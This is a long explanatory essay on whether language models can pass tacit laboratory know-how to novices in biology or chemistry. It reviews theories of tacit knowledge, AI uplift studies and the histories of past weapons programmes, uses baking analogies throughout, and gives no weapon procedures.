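# Can language models turn tacit knowledge into practical capability in biology or chemistry?

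## What is tacit knowledge, and what would count as help from a language model?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words or have never written down. Explicit knowledge is whatever someone has set down in words, figures or pictures that another person can follow. A bread recipe is explicit, while the baker's sense that today's dough needs another ten minutes is mostly tacit. Laboratory science depends on both kinds. Because much of the know-how behind an experiment is never written down, people who study biological and chemical weapons have long counted the lack of it among the barriers to making them. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might lower this barrier. They draw on a very wide range of written sources and answer follow-up questions, so they might give a beginner some of what used to require a teacher. Whether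 they do depends on which know-how the beginner lacks and on what counts as help.

Biologists say that a colleague whose experiments keep working when other people's fail has "magic hands." The New York Times (2026) described one such technician, whom a start-up filmed at work to capture what protocols (the written instructions for an experiment) leave out. The recording showed that she started her timer late without realizing it, so one chemical step ran for 120 seconds instead of the prescribed 90. The extra time improved the result.

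### More than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. The philosopher Tim Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) that the slogan could mean either that we cannot tell everything at once or that there are parts we could never tell at all. The difference matters a lot for a language model, because it can repeat what someone has managed to put into words but has much less to go on where nobody has.

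Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, classified tacit knowledge as relational, somatic or collective, depending on why it stays unspoken (*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, 2010).

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down if someone made the effort. A baker leaves "let the butter soften first" out of a recipe because it doesn't occur to her that a reader might not know it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins calls this "mismatched saliences" and gives deliberate secrecy as another reason such knowledge goes unwritten.

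Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright, in which the rider steers toward the side they are tipping to, along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. Nobody rides by calculating this, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collins therefore holds that science can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, even if reading the explanation doesn't help a person learn to ride.

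Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A surgical team that has worked together for years knows when to stop talking, who will reach for what, and how much delay is normal. A newcomer who has memorised the checklist can still lack this knowledge. Collins considers this kind of tacit knowledge the hardest to put into words, because it depends on living in a society and absorbing its standards. He argues that machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much a loaf can vary and still count as good.

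Writers on weapons usually use "collective tacit knowledge" more narrowly, to mean what a particular team knows. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) that this knowledge is more than the sum of what the members know, and that it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. If she is right, coaching cannot give it to one person working alone.

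Collins's best-known case shows how hard it is to tell the kinds of tacit knowledge apart from outside. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which American laboratories already had working. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had talked to someone who had already built one. One difficulty was that a particular electrical lead had to be short. Builders who copied a working machine copied the short lead without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton reasonably objects that it is odd to call this knowledge when nobody knew it. Either way, no text could have explained that the lead had to be short until somebody noticed it, and after that one sentence would have been enough.

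Collins later judged that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational. They still had to get it in person, because relational knowledge feels the same to the learner as the other kinds until someone spells it out, and the kinds usually come together. So a record of experts having to travel and work side by side shows that the know-how was unwritten at the time, but not that it was impossible to write down.

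Thornton also objects that when Collins says robot cyclists make bicycle-riding "not quite so tacit after all", Collins is judging how tacit the task is rather than how tacit any rider's knowledge is. Whether anyone can state the know-how is a separate question from whether a given person can act on the statement.

### Sorting skills by how long they take to learn

Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) focus instead on the learner in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a paper from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio. They keep a version of the older classification (their "weak" tacit knowledge is close to Collins's relational kind), but argue that for judging risk it matters more how hard a skill is to acquire and whether a dangerous outcome depends on it at all. They place laboratory skills on a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement. The skills and times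 below come from their paper, and the kitchen parallels are added to make the skills familiar.

| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn | Kitchen parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate hand movements with a clear standard of success | Days with supervision, weeks without | Kneading dough |
| Running a workflow | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months | Getting a whole dinner to the table at once |
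| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months | Seeing that the yeast was dead |
| Optimising a protocol | Adjusting for equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years | Reworking a recipe for a different oven and flour |
| Diagnosing new failures | Working out problems that no document covers | Years | Finding out why a trusted recipe has stopped working |

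These times are estimates based on the SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not measurements. The spectrum includes learning time, which Collins's scheme leaves out. Someone may pick up a somatic skill in an afternoon even if it is impossible to describe, and may need years to reach an expert judgement that can be described perfectly.

It also shows how much depends on the definition. Olvera (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge*, counts pipetting, or moving small measured volumes of liquid with a hand-held instrument, as part of the barrier because the right touch varies with the liquid, the instrument and the room, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Jia and colleagues put pipetting at the easy end of their table. Both can be right, since a keen student can make 50 attempts fairly quickly. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, called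 the account a slight exaggeration and thought ordinary hand-eye coordination was enough for most solutions. The claim that "tacit knowledge remains a barrier" can therefore refer to a barrier of weeks, if it is about pipetting, or of years, if it is about diagnosing new failures.

SecureBio worries that the one broad label "tacit knowledge" makes the barrier look higher than it is, and its scientists argue that the simplest routes to harm need only foundational skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has the opposite worry, that analysts define tacit knowledge as tips an expert could recite and then conclude that better software will replace it. That definition leaves out personal habits the expert is unaware of, the communal knowledge of teams, and the working culture of organisations. Even before chatbots, Revill and Jefferson (2014) called tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery concept" in discussions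 of biological weapons, and thought that information technology had partly eroded some aspects of it. Neither worry can be settled without naming the skill and the task that is supposed to need it.

### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from a vast body of text. During training, it predicts what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between its simple processing units to reduce its errors. Further training, based partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes it better at following instructions. Many models are also trained on pictures and sound, so a user can photograph a sunken cake, ask what went wrong, and get an answer based on what many bakers have written about sunken cakes. The model composes this answer from the patterns it has learned, without looking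 anything up unless the developer has added a search tool. One baker may have explained on a forum what another left out of a recipe, so relational know-how seems to be the kind a model is most likely to supply. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that these systems still sometimes produce false statements, and a beginner may be unable to tell a sound tip from an invented one.

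### From information to capability

Arguments about models and weapons often confuse four things: information, understanding, carrying out a task, and having a working capability. Someone who owns a sourdough recipe, for example, has information. Someone who can say why the dough must rest, and who notices that a misprint has multiplied the salt by ten, understands the recipe. Someone who bakes one good loaf has carried out a task. Someone with a working capability can bake good loaves every week, in quantity, from whatever flour the shop has, and has the supplies and helpers to do it.

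A person can have one of these without another. The laser builders who copied the short lead carried out a task without understanding it, and many people who understand bread bake badly. Evidence about one therefore does not carry over to the next without further argument. A model's high score on a fixed set of questions shows what the model can state, but gives little evidence of what its user could do. If volunteers write a better plan with a model's help, that is evidence about planning. Only people handling real materials can show whether they can carry out a task, and even success at that falls short of a capability.

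Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both emphasize the gap between having information and being able to use it. Olvera observes that instructions for many laboratory techniques have been published for decades, so finding them is not the hard part. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that written instructions suit the place where they were written. Water, equipment and local expertise differ elsewhere, so users must adapt the text, which takes some of the judgement they lack. A project also has stages beyond any single task, each requiring its own skills, and someone must fit them together. These are strong reasons not to infer capability from a test score. They are weaker evidence that models cannot help with execution, because people now ask models every day how to adapt instructions to things like an unusual oven, so whether models help with execution has to be measured.

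### Uplift, and compared with what

Help from a model is usually measured as uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the internet or the other tools they would otherwise use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability that is due to the model, relative to public tools alone. Uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline. A model that produces an excellent bread recipe gives no uplift to a person who would have found an equally good one by searching.

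*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, *U* = *HAI*/*H*, where *HAI* is the performance of people with the model and *H* is the performance of people with only conventional tools. A value of 1 means no gain. If 20 of 100 beginners bake a decent loaf with a search engine and 30 of 100 do so with a model, *U* is 1.5. When performance is a success rate, as here, statisticians call *U* a risk ratio.

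Ratios can mislead when success rates are low. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 3 in 100 gives *U* = 3, twice the figure in the bread example, though it adds only 2 successes per 100 people instead of 10. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a capability the person did not have before. A small trial is weak evidence for that conclusion, because when none of 20 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

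Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its output. This is possible for tasks done on a computer or on paper, but not for laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot physically do.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer because it can be zero or negative. The 16 practitioners they interviewed, all with experience of running uplift studies, described a baseline that keeps changing. People get better at using models, and AI tools are now so common in everyday work that it is hard to say what "without AI" should mean. Organisations also use the term differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Some apply it to any gain in human performance, others only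 to help with serious harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

The same guidelines offer a test for loose claims. A sound claim should fit in one sentence that gives the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change in a stated outcome, the comparison and the period. For know-how in biology and chemistry, the main questions are which people and task the claim covers and what the comparison is.

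Recent studies differ widely in whom they test and what they ask participants to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five bench tasks over eight weeks, and compared those who had models and the internet with those who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also used an internet-only baseline but gave novices problems to solve on a computer. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field, and had experts grade written plans. Because these studies all use the words "novices" and "uplift", readers could easily mistake them for repeats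 of one experiment.

The outcome to measure also depends on who the user is assumed to be. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that for a lone, low-skilled person with few resources, uplift might mean getting through a procedure with poor supplies. It recommends recording mistakes and progress at each stage, not only whether people finish, because a pass-or-fail score would rate someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who fails at an early one.

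## Did missing know-how hold back past weapons programmes?

Long before language models existed, governments and at least one wealthy religious cult tried to turn other people's written science into weapons. It usually took longer than they expected, and some never succeeded. Scholars of these programmes tend to cite missing know-how as a main reason. There is good evidence that it mattered, but its effect is much harder to measure because programmes that lacked know-how often also lacked good managers or a stable place to work.

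### Copying the atomic bomb

The best-known argument of this kind comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Using historical records and the recollections of bomb designers, they argued that bomb design depends on knowledge that people have but documents leave out. If the designers stopped work without training successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented, and a later generation would have to redo much of the inventing.

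Two attempts to copy the American atomic bomb support the argument. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that his colleagues were about to test. Although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain's copy also took longer than the original and differed significantly from it. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to engineering skills that each country had to develop afresh.

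Missing know-how was only part of what held past weapons programmes back. The Soviet Union was also struggling to produce plutonium after a devastating war, and nobody knows how long its physicists would have taken without the information Klaus Fuchs passed them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other things a country needs for a bomb, including nuclear fuel, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and says the list is incomplete. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. This matters for terrorism because a small group doesn't have to meet an army's standards.

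Weapons designers interviewed at two American laboratories were emphatic that computer simulations had not replaced human judgement, even though a single program could run to a million lines of code. The designers had an obvious interest in saying that their expertise was still needed, but they also worked with the software and could see what it left for them to decide.

### What former weapons scientists remember

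Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology. With Kathleen Vogel, who studies the social side of science and technology, she recorded oral histories from people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says these conversations convinced her that knowledge was the main barrier, and that even first-rate civilian biologists needed years to become weapons scientists.

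Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from the nearby university. They took about five years to learn the specialised work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists from another institute. Veterans of the American programme, which could recruit from Harvard and MIT, said they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

Her most useful case is a transfer between two Soviet sites. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent a sample and about 400 pages of documents to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, and the plant needed three more years of experiments to produce a weapon, which differed from the institute's original design.

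A good chatbot might have shortened the first two years of that delay, because the staff could have asked it questions, which they couldn't do with 400 pages of text. Advice seems less likely to have shortened the last three years, because the staff had the weapon's own designers in the building and still had to find out by experiment what would work there. However, Stepnogorsk was a factory working for an army, and it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the size of the job.

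The same problem arises in ordinary laboratories. *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (Vogel, 2013) examines two widely discussed genetics experiments alongside Soviet and Iraqi weapons cases. One of the experiments had worried people because it seemed to need little more than published information and commercial supplies. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Vogel found that it depended on a manual technique that textbooks describe but some people in the laboratory did much better than others. A young researcher came from Belgium to New York to learn it in person from experts, and could do it after about a year. When he went home, he couldn't repeat his success.

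Missing know-how may take only a sentence to write down and still be hard to apply, as an example from physics shows. During the Cold War, Western scientists did not believe Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire crystals, which were much higher than their own. A former Soviet scientist later visited a British laboratory and showed how he got them. He greased the thread that held the crystal with oil from his own skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists still needed about a year to get the same results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they kept trying because they had seen for themselves that it was possible.

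She also describes asking a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said at first that it would be easy. But when she asked him to talk her through the whole process, he remembered at each stage something they would have to know or someone they would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. American veterans reacted the same way. She takes this as a sign that experts forget how much they know. Some of the effect may come from the exercise itself, since almost any job sounds harder once someone has to list the steps.

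### Secrecy, loyalty and Aum Shinrikyo

Smaller programmes did worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy makes it harder for know-how to spread. Managers who fear discovery split up the work and limit who may talk to whom, so a scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. Her 2014 book with the same main title expands the argument and covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

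Secret programmes also tend to promote people for loyalty. Iraq's leaders replaced competent scientists with government loyalists. In South Africa, a dentist once ran a facility because the head of the programme trusted him.

Aum Shinrikyo is the case that writers on terrorism cite most, because it had advantages that few terrorist groups have. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the cult spent an estimated six years and $10 million trying to make biological weapons, and it never produced one that worked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says its resources and stable surroundings made it operate more like a state than a typical terrorist group, but it lacked people with relevant training. One reviewer in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book with a reply from its author, says the cult also lost know-how when security fears made it move its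 work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. The cult's leaders punished failure severely, which encouraged staff to report results they didn't have.

A language model might have helped with some of this by teaching the staff basic biology and suggesting why an experiment had gone wrong, but it could not have made it safe for them to tell their leader about the failure.

### Five programmes and eight explanations

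The reviewers admired the book, but some of their criticisms concern how much it can prove. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the results of five programmes to eight factors. Three are inside each programme (how it organised work, how managers behaved, and the social setting) and five are outside it (the amount of foreign help, whether that help came when people could use it, the leaders' commitment, the economy and the location). Comparing five cases cannot separate the effects of eight causes, particularly when the causes influence one another.

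When the political scientist Alexander Montgomery asked for a table comparing the programmes factor by factor, she answered that the interactions were so complex that a table might oversimplify them. This is a fair answer for a historian, and she says openly that the factors did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. But her answer leaves no way to work out how much difference better know-how alone would have made.

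The podcast's host also asked her whether the next group might be better run, since the groups that failed were mostly dictatorships and cults with terrible managers. She replied that the failed programmes had also started without suitable expertise, and that secrecy pushes leaders to choose loyalty over competence. That pressure explains why bad management keeps recurring, but it doesn't show that every secret group must suffer from it. A very small group whose members already trust one another might suffer less.

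Whether a programme failed also depends on how success is defined. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, complained that the book never clearly defines it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote that counts only weapons able to cause mass casualties. By that standard South Africa failed, although Hymans notes that its main task was to develop assassination weapons, which death squads then used extensively. The definition also excludes the Rajneeshees, a religious group that carried out a crude salmonella attack in Oregon in 1984.

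Hymans also cites a 1979 accident in which a Soviet facility released anthrax. In other circumstances the release might have killed tens of thousands of people, and it happened years before the programme had what the book would call a finished weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Hymans has a point about danger to the public, since something can be deadly without meeting military requirements. But the accident happened at a state facility with trained staff, so it doesn't show what beginners could do.

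Historians also have an unrepresentative sample, because they can study only exposed programmes and will miss competent groups that gave up early or stayed hidden. Nor does the rarity of biological attacks prove that missing know-how prevented them. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, observes that terrorists can usually get what they want sooner and more reliably with conventional weapons, so some people who could have overcome the know-how barrier may never have tried.

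Hymans is confident that a lone terrorist producing a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement is "a complete Hollywood fantasy". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more careful. When Montgomery wondered whether it might be better to let enemies waste effort on biological weapons, she objected that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". Capable language models change the context, so by her reasoning we can't assume that new programmes will fail because earlier ones did.

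### Does new technology remove the need for skill?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that since the 1980s commentators have said that each advance in biotechnology would let untrained people make biological weapons. They said it about DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now they say it about AI. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative, and she does not think these advances have changed things as much as many people fear.

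She mainly objects that such warnings usually concern a single stage of the work, often the first, and leave out how the stages fit together. If planning takes two months of a three-year project, a tool that halves the planning time saves one month out of thirty-six, and it saves nothing if the project later collapses because the teams' work doesn't fit together.

In the interview she gives three reasons why the narrative survives. First, analysts reasoned from nuclear weapons, where getting the material is a huge obstacle. Because biological materials and equipment have many peaceful uses and are easier to obtain, they concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make as well. Second, the old programmes have closed, so few practitioners are left to correct them. Third, officials and security experts have repeated the claim so often that people take it for granted. In a 2013 talk summarised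 by Patel, Vogel similarly criticised American analysts for concentrating on written knowledge and on what a technology can do, while overlooking the tacit knowledge needed to use it.

This is a good argument against alarm over a tool that does one job, but a weaker one against alarm over a language model, which someone can consult at every stage, including about how to divide up work or run a meeting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a model's instructions are still only explicit knowledge, and that a user without enough background can't tell when they are wrong. Wrong advice is a real problem, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports plenty of it in transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial. But errors in a model's advice are a different barrier from knowledge that nobody can put into words, and better models could reduce them.

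Earlier false alarms also don't prove that the current one is false. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked in 2016 whether the book's claims would hold for CRISPR, and how anyone would know. Montgomery noted that the Soviet programme was so dysfunctional that its disappointing results with genetic engineering were a poor test of the technology. The five programmes are an even poorer test of AI, because none of them had anything like a language model.

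Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends watching scientists who use AI in their experiments and recording what it helps them do and where they get stuck. People on both sides of the argument could learn from this, although working scientists start with far more background than the novices in most of the warnings.

### The argument that the work can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey (2025) most directly challenge the treatment of tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, they argue that safety assessments of AI models rely too much on this barrier and may create a false sense of security.

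*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, breaks tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and asks whether someone could give useful guidance on each. Once a person can express a piece of know-how in words, it is no longer tacit, and a model may be able to supply it. For instance, a baker's feeling that the dough is ready might depend on how far it has risen and how quickly it springs back when pressed, both of which are easy to describe.

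The weak point in the argument is the step from describing each part of a task to being able to do all of it. The British physicists knew about the skin oil and still needed a year. Brent and McKelvey's evidence for this step is mainly a case study of a Norwegian extremist with no formal scientific training who taught himself demanding chemistry from internet sources and built a bomb. He worked alone from the first idea to the attack, and his notes were partly a laboratory diary and partly a manual for others. Besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work within practical limits and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in research on animal viruses.

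This case is evidence against the view that work of this kind always needs a teacher or a team, but it doesn't show that most people could do the same. Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, just as the historians mostly chose programmes that failed, and nobody knows how many others tried to teach themselves similar chemistry and gave up. He also worked without a language model, so his success is evidence that the internet was already enough for one very determined person, but it doesn't show how much a model would add.

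The comparison with biology is even less reliable, because two equally complex tasks can go wrong in different ways. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them, and that experience with one organism often doesn't carry over to another. Aum Shinrikyo is a rare case of a single organisation pursuing both kinds of weapon, under the same leader and in the same culture of fear. It used a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 but never made a working biological weapon. The comparison is rough, since the cult may not have put equal talent into both efforts, but it is still a reason not to assume that success in chemistry predicts success in biology.

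Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task and judged their guidance accurate. Those conversations are evidence of what the models could explain, but they don't establish whether a beginner could have followed their guidance.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that basic laboratory skills are too common to be much of a barrier. Their argument doesn't require that all know-how can be written down. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer new biological systems. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. The SecureBio team also says that training materials are easy to find, that beginners can become competent within weeks, and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes. They agree that expert judgement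 remains a real obstacle.

Many people have these skills, but most graduates learned them in courses with teachers and equipment, so the numbers aren't evidence that a person can easily pick them up alone. The teenagers working at home are closer to the case that worries people, though they are probably unusually keen, as an attacker might be too. Perhaps more importantly, if well over 100,000 people a year graduate with some training in biology, the person to worry about may not be a novice, and a barrier that stops only novices protects against fewer people than it seems to.

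SecureBio's conclusion depends most on its claim that the simplest route to causing harm requires only foundational skills. If that is right, the struggles of Soviet factories have little bearing on the danger, but otherwise the number of people who can do basic laboratory work is a poor measure of it. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because nobody can responsibly publish the details that would settle it.

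The two sides also ask about different outcomes. Jia and colleagues ask whether a non-expert could carry out the laboratory work needed to produce a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether a group could produce a tested weapon capable of mass casualties. Inexperience could be a weak barrier to the laboratory work even if missing know-how is a strong barrier to the weapon. Researchers can partly test the first question by giving volunteers harmless laboratory tasks, but no ethical experiment could test the second from start to finish.

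## Which kinds of know-how can a model pass on?

Suppose a beginner's first sourdough loaf comes out flat and heavy, although she followed the recipe exactly, including the five-hour rise. The baker who wrote the recipe had a warm kitchen and didn't think to mention it. Hers is much colder, and cold dough can easily need twice as long.

A recipe may not cover baking in a cold kitchen, but many bakers have written about it in books, on forums and under videos. Scientists also share what they have learned from practice. The New York Times mentions a journal of filmed experiments that the biologist Moshe Pritsker created in 2006, and a website where researchers have shared and discussed their protocols since 2014. A language model trained on such material might combine scattered remarks into advice on a person's specific problem.

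Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave an early account of how a model could pass on know-how. Unlike a search engine, a model can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it in terms a non-expert can follow, and point out variables the user didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink also expected models to become laboratory assistants that give tailored instructions and help when an experiment fails. He called the risks he described "still largely speculative" and left open whether 2023 models taught people better than a search engine did.

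### From scattered remarks to advice

Suppose the beginner writes that her bread was flat and heavy. One baker has linked heavy bread to too short a rise, and another has linked slow rising to cold. The model can combine these to suggest that a cold kitchen may have slowed the rise, an explanation that neither baker wrote down in full. To fit the explanation to her kitchen, its reply can include a question about how warm the room was. She would not have mentioned this or typed it into a search engine, because she had no idea that it mattered.

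A photograph of the cut loaf helps too. Dough that has risen for too long also bakes flat but needs the opposite remedy, and a photograph can often distinguish the two problems, since tight, gummy bread with a few large holes usually means that the rise was too short. But a photograph of the finished loaf can't show how the dough felt or how active her starter was (the culture of wild yeast and bacteria that makes sourdough rise).

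She bakes again, reports the result and gets revised advice. How much effort this saves depends on how many possible faults the model can rule out. If six faults are equally likely and she corrects one per loaf, she needs 3.5 loaves on average to find the right one. If the model can first rule out three of the six with one good question, the average drops to two. But if it wrongly rules out the real fault, she can correct all the others without fixing the bread.

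Baking bread suits this kind of learning because an attempt takes about a day and anyone can tell when a loaf is bad. Laboratory work is often slower. The New York Times article notes that researchers may spend months preparing a line of engineered cells, only for the cells to die for no obvious reason. A model can't give useful feedback on a result until the researchers have it.

### Learning from what experts do

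Programmers traditionally had to specify every step of a task, so they could not automate a skill that nobody could describe. A language model instead learns patterns from examples, and the people who produced the examples may have been unaware of some of those patterns.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) reported that workers who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The less skilled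 workers also began to write more like the highly skilled ones, which the economists treat as suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the better workers' tacit knowledge.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested the idea more directly. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert maths tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and condensed the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave the OpenAI model GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. Then 456 people who had never tutored maths wrote replies to children's mistakes, with one of several guides or none.

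On a scale from 0 to 10, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the guide based on interviews they scored 0.43 below, and with the model's guide they scored about the same as the experts. A guide that the model wrote without seeing any conversations was no better than the interview guide. The improvement over the interview guide therefore came from the examples of expert behaviour, not from the model's general reading.

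The model's guide had a clear advantage over the interview guide only in how caring the replies were, not in how useful they were to the child. This seems to be partly because the model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies written with it opened with something like "Good try". The experts could easily have given this advice themselves, but it got lost among the many options in the interview guide. GPT-4o also scored the replies. The researchers compared its scores with those of experienced tutors on a sample of replies, but a model may still favour the habits it recommends.

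Tutors and support workers do this work in writing, so a transcript records nearly all of it, but it would leave out most of what matters in a physical skill like kneading dough.

### Know-how that someone could write down

Relational know-how, which people could write down but usually don't, is the most promising kind for a model to pass on. For example, one sentence is enough to explain the effect of a cold kitchen. But someone first has to put the know-how into words, which can be hard. According to Commoncog, a website about expertise, researchers who study how experts make decisions often need weeks or months to do this for an expert.

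Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that relational know-how circulates in conversation first and reaches the written record only later. Their example is the laser with the short lead, which Collins studied in the 1970s. Newcomers could not have learned to keep the lead short from a model trained on the publications of the time, but they could have from one trained a few years later. Science keeps producing new know-how of this kind, so a model should be more helpful with an established technique than with a recent one.

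Similarly, in the customer-support study, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom seen but which still appeared often enough in its training data.

Some laboratories now try to shorten the delay by recording scientists at work. At Transfyr, the start-up that filmed the technician with the late timer, scientists wear cameras and quietly describe what they are doing while software writes a description of every few seconds of video. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* presents a similar system that combines video, speech and written instructions. Such recordings can capture habits that experts don't know they have, but they also capture thousands of irrelevant details, and someone has to work out which details matter. Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, suggested to the New York Times that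 Transfyr track half the experiments in 50 laboratories and see whether those experiments make more progress.

### Skill in the hands

A beginner can read a perfect description of how to shape a loaf and still tear the dough. She has to feel it resist, pull a little less hard, and try again. Sandbrink therefore expected AI assistants to do little to teach somatic knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette.

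A model might still make the practice more efficient. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that researchers at Stanford and Princeton have tried in early pilot tests. Glasses stream video to an AI, which compares the wearer's actions with the written protocol, talks them through the steps and points out lapses in technique. A beginner working alone would otherwise have nobody to tell her that she is handling the material too roughly.

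However, software that checks people against a protocol would presumably have flagged the technician's extra 30 seconds as a mistake, even though they improved her result. Such software can bring a beginner up to the written standard, but it needs another source to teach what good practitioners do differently.

Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or in the field about using AI for physical tasks. The interviewees doubted that AI could match a person's tacit knowledge and judgement. Some did work in which the consequences of an AI error would be too serious, such as operating on rodents' brains to implant sensors, and others worked in places where using any device is awkward. These are opinions, not tests of what the tools can do. The interviewees were also already trained, so they had less to gain from imperfect AI coaching than a beginner with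 no teacher would.

Removing the need for a skill is often easier than teaching it. An electric mixer kneads dough for people who can't, and laboratory robots can do some kinds of handling for people who lack the skill. The barrier remains where neither practice nor a machine will do, but it may be low for individual manual techniques, since the SecureBio scientists estimate that these take days or weeks to learn.

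### What a group knows

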